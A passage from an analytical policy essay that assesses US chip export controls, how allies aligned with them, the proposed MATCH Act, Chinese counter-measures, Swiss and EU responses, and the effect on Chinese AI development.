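Both governments hesitated, mainly because they saw a different threat than the United States did, according to Fischer. Most Europeans considered Russia far more dangerous than China. Japan had a territorial dispute with China and worried about Taiwan, but China was also its largest trading partner. According to press reports, Tokyo wanted controls tough enough to send Beijing a message while leaving Japanese companies room to do business in China.

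They also objected to how Washington had gone about it. Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, said in late 2022 that the Netherlands would not copy the American measures "one-to-one".

In January 2023 the US, Dutch and Japanese governments reportedly reached an agreement "in principle". They published few details and avoided naming China. Writing in March, Fischer thought the agreement seemed a great success for the administration, but she expected the Dutch and Japanese controls to be weaker than the American ones. She noted that Washington had considerable leverage as both countries' protector, but that it was unclear whether Washington had used it. A former Biden official later told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch had agreed only "under significant duress", with US extraterritorial rules as "hammers in the background". This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that the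 agreement rested less on persuasion than the public statements implied.

Japan's controls, on 23 types of equipment, took effect in July 2023, about nine months after the American rules. The Dutch controls followed in September, about eleven months after the American ones. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, had warned American companies that getting allies to join could take up to nine months.

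Chinese chipmakers used the delay to buy equipment. China imported $5 billion of chip-making equipment in June and July 2023, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan. Some of the increase may have been ordinary growth, but buyers who knew that controls were coming had a strong reason to stock up. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, later used deep ultraviolet machines to make 7-nanometre and 5-nanometre chips, well beyond the threshold in the US rules.

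Fischer was right that the allied controls would be weaker. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, calls the agreement a political success but says that Japan and the Netherlands never matched every part of the US controls. For example, they did not bar their citizens from working in advanced Chinese plants.

Part of the gap is legal. CSIS compared the powers of the United States with those of the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan:

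| Type of control | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Listed items | Can add items alone | Can generally add items alone |
| Named buyers | Entity List, which includes Chinese chip and AI firms | Narrower lists in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan; the EU has to use sanctions law |
| Particular uses | Weapons of mass destruction, and advanced chip production in China | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses, with a possible EU exception |
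| Services by citizens | Include support for advanced chip production in China | Only for weapons of mass destruction |
| Goods made abroad | Foreign Direct Product Rule | No meaningful equivalent |

The factor in the last row can determine whether a control works. When Japan tightened its licensing of certain chemicals for South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which the Japanese rules did not cover.

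Law explains only part of the delay. Japan used a 1949 statute for its 2023 controls, and the Dutch used an existing EU regulation. CSIS therefore blames the delay at least partly on weak diplomacy or a lack of political will, without deciding between them. This supports Fischer's emphasis on the allies' interests. Still, the Dutch and Japanese governments could not have matched every American control in 2023 simply by deciding to.

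### Can Washington do without consent?

Washington has meanwhile extended its own jurisdiction. In October 2023 it claimed control over certain advanced lithography machines with any amount of American content. In December 2024 it extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to foreign chip-making equipment that contains any US-origin chip. Chips made with American machines count as US-origin under the rule, so CSIS concludes that it covers effectively every chip in the world. The rule applied to South Korean equipment makers, but they could be exempted if their government adopted equivalent controls.

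The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in 2026, would go further. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, allies would have 150 days to match US restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they did not, BIS would have to extend US jurisdiction to all allied chip-making tools built with American technology. The office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, says that the bill as introduced would also have cut off foreign servicing of equipment at every plant run by SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese companies.

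Supporters of the MATCH Act describe much the same problem as Fischer. According to one statement in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, US rules stricter than the allies' put "American companies last". Their best example is the servicing of chipmaking tools in China. Trump officials pressed the Dutch and Japanese to stop it in 2025, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron could still maintain advanced tools in Chinese plants where American companies could not.

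The disagreement is over what to do about this. Supporters of the bill believe the allies will comply if the threat is credible, and the 2023 agreement gives this view some support. American technology is also so widespread that few companies could give it up soon. Neither Fischer nor Lind and Mastanduno give an example of a chip equipment maker that has removed American parts from its products. Lind and Mastanduno rely on the example of satellites, where the US market share fell for several reasons.

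There is better evidence that allies can refuse. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union and applied them to European companies working on a Soviet pipeline. European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts, and Lind and Mastanduno judge that the embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union. Washington has more leverage over ASML than it had over the pipeline companies. But punishing ASML by withholding American parts would also hurt the chipmakers, including American ones, that depend on its machines.

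Lind and Mastanduno also expect controls to grow until allies stop cooperating. In the 1980s, the Pentagon insisted on restricting personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. The committee text of the MATCH Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) requires a review of "chokepoint" equipment, meaning tools with so few suppliers that a restriction cuts off everyone who needs them. Officials would repeat the review every year for five years, giving them regular opportunities to add more controls.

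European governments have responded to the bill much as Fischer would have expected. Up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on a Dutch newspaper. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch objections at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, 2026, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), Chinese state agency Xinhua's summary of a Politico report. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", but also offered closer coordination. People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) quotes the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, calling the bill "extremely unwise".

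Despite the objections, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that negotiators had softened the part on servicing so that ASML could still maintain restricted machines in China with Washington's permission.

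## Effects on China and on third countries

Export controls are one of several barriers that the United States and China have raised between their technology industries. In *US-China "Tech Decoupling"*, Fischer (2022) describes the result as a partial decoupling, in which the two countries are separating some of their supply chains, investment, talent and data.

The first Trump administration tightened controls on Chinese investment, put Huawei and other companies on the Entity List, and scrutinised the work of Chinese scientists in the United States. The Biden administration softened the language but continued the policy. It restricted high-end Nvidia and AMD processors, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for American chip research, manufacturing and training. Officials gave many reasons for these measures, including bringing back jobs and protecting minorities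 in China, so their success is hard to judge. A measure can fail to hold back Chinese technology and still bring back some factory jobs.

Fischer thinks American pressure intensified China's drive for technological self-reliance, but the drive began earlier, which she says the American debate initially overlooked. China had been trying to reduce its reliance on Western technology since at least 2006, when it adopted a long-term programme for science and technology. The industrial plan Made in China 2025 followed, and later the "dual circulation" strategy, which aims to reduce dependence on other countries while making Chinese industries competitive abroad. The government invested heavily in chips and AI and kept foreign companies out of sensitive sectors such as cloud services. It also promoted RISC-V, an open standard for chip design that reduces the need for foreign companies' proprietary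 designs.

### What decoupling costs

Fischer expects decoupling to hurt both the United States and China. Very few companies can do the most demanding chip-making work, so neither country can easily move or copy those parts of the supply chain. Companies lose sales, and consumers pay more for imports. Innovation may also suffer, because technology companies fund research from worldwide revenue and researchers move less freely between the two countries.

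Fischer cites the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, on the lost sales. The Chamber estimated that if American chip companies lost access to China, the United States would lose up to $124 billion in output and $12 billion in research spending, and more than 100,000 jobs would be at risk. According to the Chamber's *Semiconductors Fact Sheet*, the $124 billion estimate is for a complete end to American chip sales to China, which would cost the industry $83 billion in revenue a year. The Chamber's low estimate for lost output, $54 billion, is for a partial loss of sales.

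Sales never fell to zero, because the controls covered advanced chips but not most ordinary ones. The estimate is an upper limit based on a complete loss of sales, and it comes from an organisation whose members want to keep selling to China. The Rhodium Group, a research firm that worked on the study with the Chamber, also expected some foreign companies to "de-Americanize" their chip business, much as Fischer later warned.

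Nvidia, the company most exposed to the chip controls, has not cut its research spending as feared. Its research spending rose from $7.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $12.9 billion in the year to January 2025, while its revenue rose from $27 billion to $130.5 billion. Nvidia would probably have earned still more with free access to China, but demand elsewhere far outweighed the loss. Equipment makers have fewer customers, so they can't count on other buyers to make up for lost sales to China.

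Fischer's paper does not mention that China can restrict exports too, a risk that has since become important. China passed an export control law in 2020. In August 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and in December 2024 it banned their export to the United States. In April 2025, after new American tariffs, it extended licensing to seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within two months, shortages had stopped some production lines at carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, Europe and Japan.

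That October China went further and claimed control over foreign-made goods containing small amounts of its rare earths, much as the United States does for American technology under the Foreign Direct Product Rule. China suspended the October rules in November 2025 as part of a truce. In return, Washington suspended a new rule that had extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies. Chinese controls had thus secured some American restraint, but they had also harmed companies in third countries.

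### Advice for Switzerland and the EU

Fischer thinks it is neither desirable nor feasible for Switzerland to choose between an American and a Chinese technology sphere, or to duplicate supply chains. She advises the government to list strategic technologies, check their supply chains for weak points and take targeted measures. She also wants it to keep investing in universities and start-ups, and to make their staff more alert to illicit transfers of know-how. Because this involves foreign, economic, science and security policy, several ministries would have to work together.

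Fischer defines a strategic technology as any advanced technology that is key to Switzerland's prosperity, its internal and external security, or its values. This definition is at least as broad as the American phrase "essential to the national security", and it does little to help officials decide which technologies to leave off the list.

Her most distinctive proposal is that Switzerland become a "tech intermediary". As a neutral, stable and technologically advanced country, it could start and host joint US-Chinese projects on food shortages, water and renewable energy. She discussed Switzerland's position again in the 2023 study *US-China Interdependence: Implications for Switzerland*, written with Foulon and Kamasa and published by ETH Zurich.

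Swiss policy was already close to her advice not to choose sides. *Strategic Choices for Switzerland in the US-China Competition*, a 2023 book chapter, places Swiss foreign policy firmly in the "hedging zone", especially towards China. According to Swissinfo, Switzerland has had a free trade agreement with China for about a decade and wants to update it. Swissinfo also quotes the political scientist Daniel Kinderman as saying that decoupling from China would be "unsustainable for the economy at the moment".

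The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 let 18 favoured countries and territories buy advanced AI chips with few limits and set caps for most others, including Switzerland. Switzerland's national supercomputer, Alps, runs on more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, the kind of dependence Fischer wanted the government to look for. Neutrality alone does not explain the decision, since neutral Ireland was in the top tier while Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, were not. Switzerland's good relations with the United States and China did not exempt it from the caps, but it lost no chips because the United States never enforced the rule.

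In May 2025 Switzerland began controlling exports of advanced technologies, including quantum computers and semiconductor technology. Other Western countries had adopted similar controls after Russia blocked them in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Switzerland thus moved closer to the Western side on export controls while it kept trading with both sides. A control list identifies what Switzerland should withhold from others, whereas Fischer proposed a list of what others could withhold from Switzerland.

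Switzerland has had some success as an intermediary in trade, but not in technology. In April 2025 it sent senior politicians to the United States and China at the same time (Tang and Miller, 2025, *Switzerland sends top politicians to U.S. and China at the same time*). The next month American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva and agreed to cut tariffs temporarily. Hosting the talks gave Switzerland little protection from American tariffs. In August the United States put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, which it lowered to 15% only after a separate deal.

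Fischer warned in 2023 that if the EU did not work out its own position, member states might make separate deals with Washington that affected the others. The EU had stayed out of the Dutch negotiations with Washington over chip equipment, and its two most senior officials at the time disagreed about how tough to be on China.

The Diffusion Rule showed how easily Washington could divide the EU even without such deals. It placed ten member states in its top tier and the other seventeen below it, although all belong to a single market. By late 2026 the EU was more active, and its trade commissioner and several governments publicly backed the Dutch against the MATCH Act. But they were still reacting to an American bill, whereas Fischer had wanted the EU to work out in advance which technologies would be controlled next.

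### The forecasts of 2023

At the end of *Silicon Curtain*, Fischer wrote that she expected the chip controls to be only the beginning, and named quantum technology, biotechnology and clean energy as possible next targets. BIS imposed export controls on quantum computers in September 2024 and on some biotechnology laboratory equipment in January 2025. In clean energy, the most important controls have come from China, which restricts exports of rare earths and some battery technology.

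She also expected more pressure on allies to pick sides. The MATCH Act is the clearest example. The 2024 quantum rule offered a milder incentive by exempting countries with equivalent controls from its new licence requirement.

US pressure now reaches well beyond allies. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips also requires licences for advanced computing items going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting. A Malaysian company may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor can install in Malaysia without one, which gives American cloud companies an advantage.

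Fischer thought a returning Trump might use more coercion to bring allies into line on China. His officials did press the Dutch and Japanese to stop servicing chipmaking tools in China, but the harshest threat to allied equipment makers, the MATCH Act, came from members of both parties in Congress. Fischer was right to expect more coercion, but the great pressure Trump's tariffs put on allies was mostly over trade rather than China.

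Fischer's clearest mistake was to expect the controls to tighten steadily. She wrote that a president of either party was unlikely to change course, because a tougher stance on China was one of the few bipartisan issues. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the American limits. It reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD*.

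After meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip, which has more than six times the H20's computing power. From January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to export it case by case. Among other conditions, Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). China could receive at most half as many H200s as American customers bought, and the US government would take up to 25% of the revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

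The House Foreign Affairs Committee later took the very unusual step of publishing the licence figures. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives the period as December 2025 to May 2026 and breaks down part of the total: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military.

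The released entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they don't show how many chips were delivered. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026, and then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, those sales would amount to 80,000 to 96,000 chips, about a tenth of the number approved.

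Congress behaved as Fischer expected. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to restrict AI chip exports, despite White House opposition (Roll Call 2026). By December, Congress was also moving to ban sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation after the H200. Fischer's forecast did not distinguish between Congress and the president. The bipartisan consensus in Congress survived, but it did not bind the president, because the 2018 law leaves licensing to the executive.

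By the end of 2026, the administration was tightening controls again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the remote-access rule, although BIS normally drafts such rules. That year, Washington approved hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese companies and also restricted their remote access to similar chips abroad. This looks more like bargaining than an attempt to freeze China's progress.

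### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Chinese developers want more chips than they can get. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The licence applications are for 3.4 million chips in half a year, seventeen times as many. Companies may ask for more than they expect to receive, Kessler had a reason to present the controls as effective, and Chinese output has probably grown since. Even so, companies would probably not apply for so many foreign chips if good domestic ones were plentiful.

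It is harder to tell how much this shortage has held back Chinese models. At a House hearing in January 2026, lawmakers and expert witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but all warned that more American chips could greatly strengthen its AI and military, Nextgov reported. Their warning implies that they thought the shortage was holding China back.

China's progress so far does not show what strict controls would achieve, because Chinese companies have never faced them. They could use chips they had bought earlier, rent computing power abroad, or buy smuggled chips or weaker ones made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first chip rules and could sell it to China until October 2023. Developers can also catch up partly by training on the outputs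 of stronger models. Even a developer that catches up in quality needs a great many chips to serve its customers.

Training one strong model may take only a small part of the chips that Chinese companies have asked for. An H200 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. If training takes 10^26 operations, the 75,000 H200s approved for Alibaba could finish it in about 39 days at 40% of that speed. On that assumption, a country that can obtain even a modest share of the world's chips can train a very capable model.

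Researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, each of which requires chips. A chip shortage may therefore slow Chinese progress mainly by limiting how many ideas developers can test. The size of a single training run does not measure this effect.

The best argument for the controls is that they make computing power scarce in China, and that Chinese models would be better without them. Beijing's interest in a licensing agreement supports this. The argument is strongest for chipmaking equipment, because without the best machines Chinese factories struggle to make good chips in large numbers, however much the government spends. China had pursued self-reliance for well over a decade before October 2022, yet Fischer noted in 2023 that it still could not make the most advanced equipment itself.

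Opponents of the controls can reply that Chinese chipmakers had lacked customers. The Chinese state wanted domestic chips, but Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's because they were better. The controls changed the companies' choice and gave Huawei a large protected market where it could earn money and improve its products. This is the most convincing version of the argument that controls speed up self-reliance, and it fits Flynn's account of the Chinese supercomputer that lost its Intel processors.

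Resuming chip sales may not reverse the effect. In 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying certain chips that Washington still allowed Nvidia to sell. Once companies know that either government can cut off the supply, they have reason to keep a domestic alternative even when the foreign chip is better.

Both arguments can be right for a time, since the chip controls create demand for Chinese chips while the equipment controls limit how many China can make. Which effect is stronger depends on how long the equipment controls keep limiting production. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which only ASML sells. The prototype produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to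 the project thought 2030 was more realistic.
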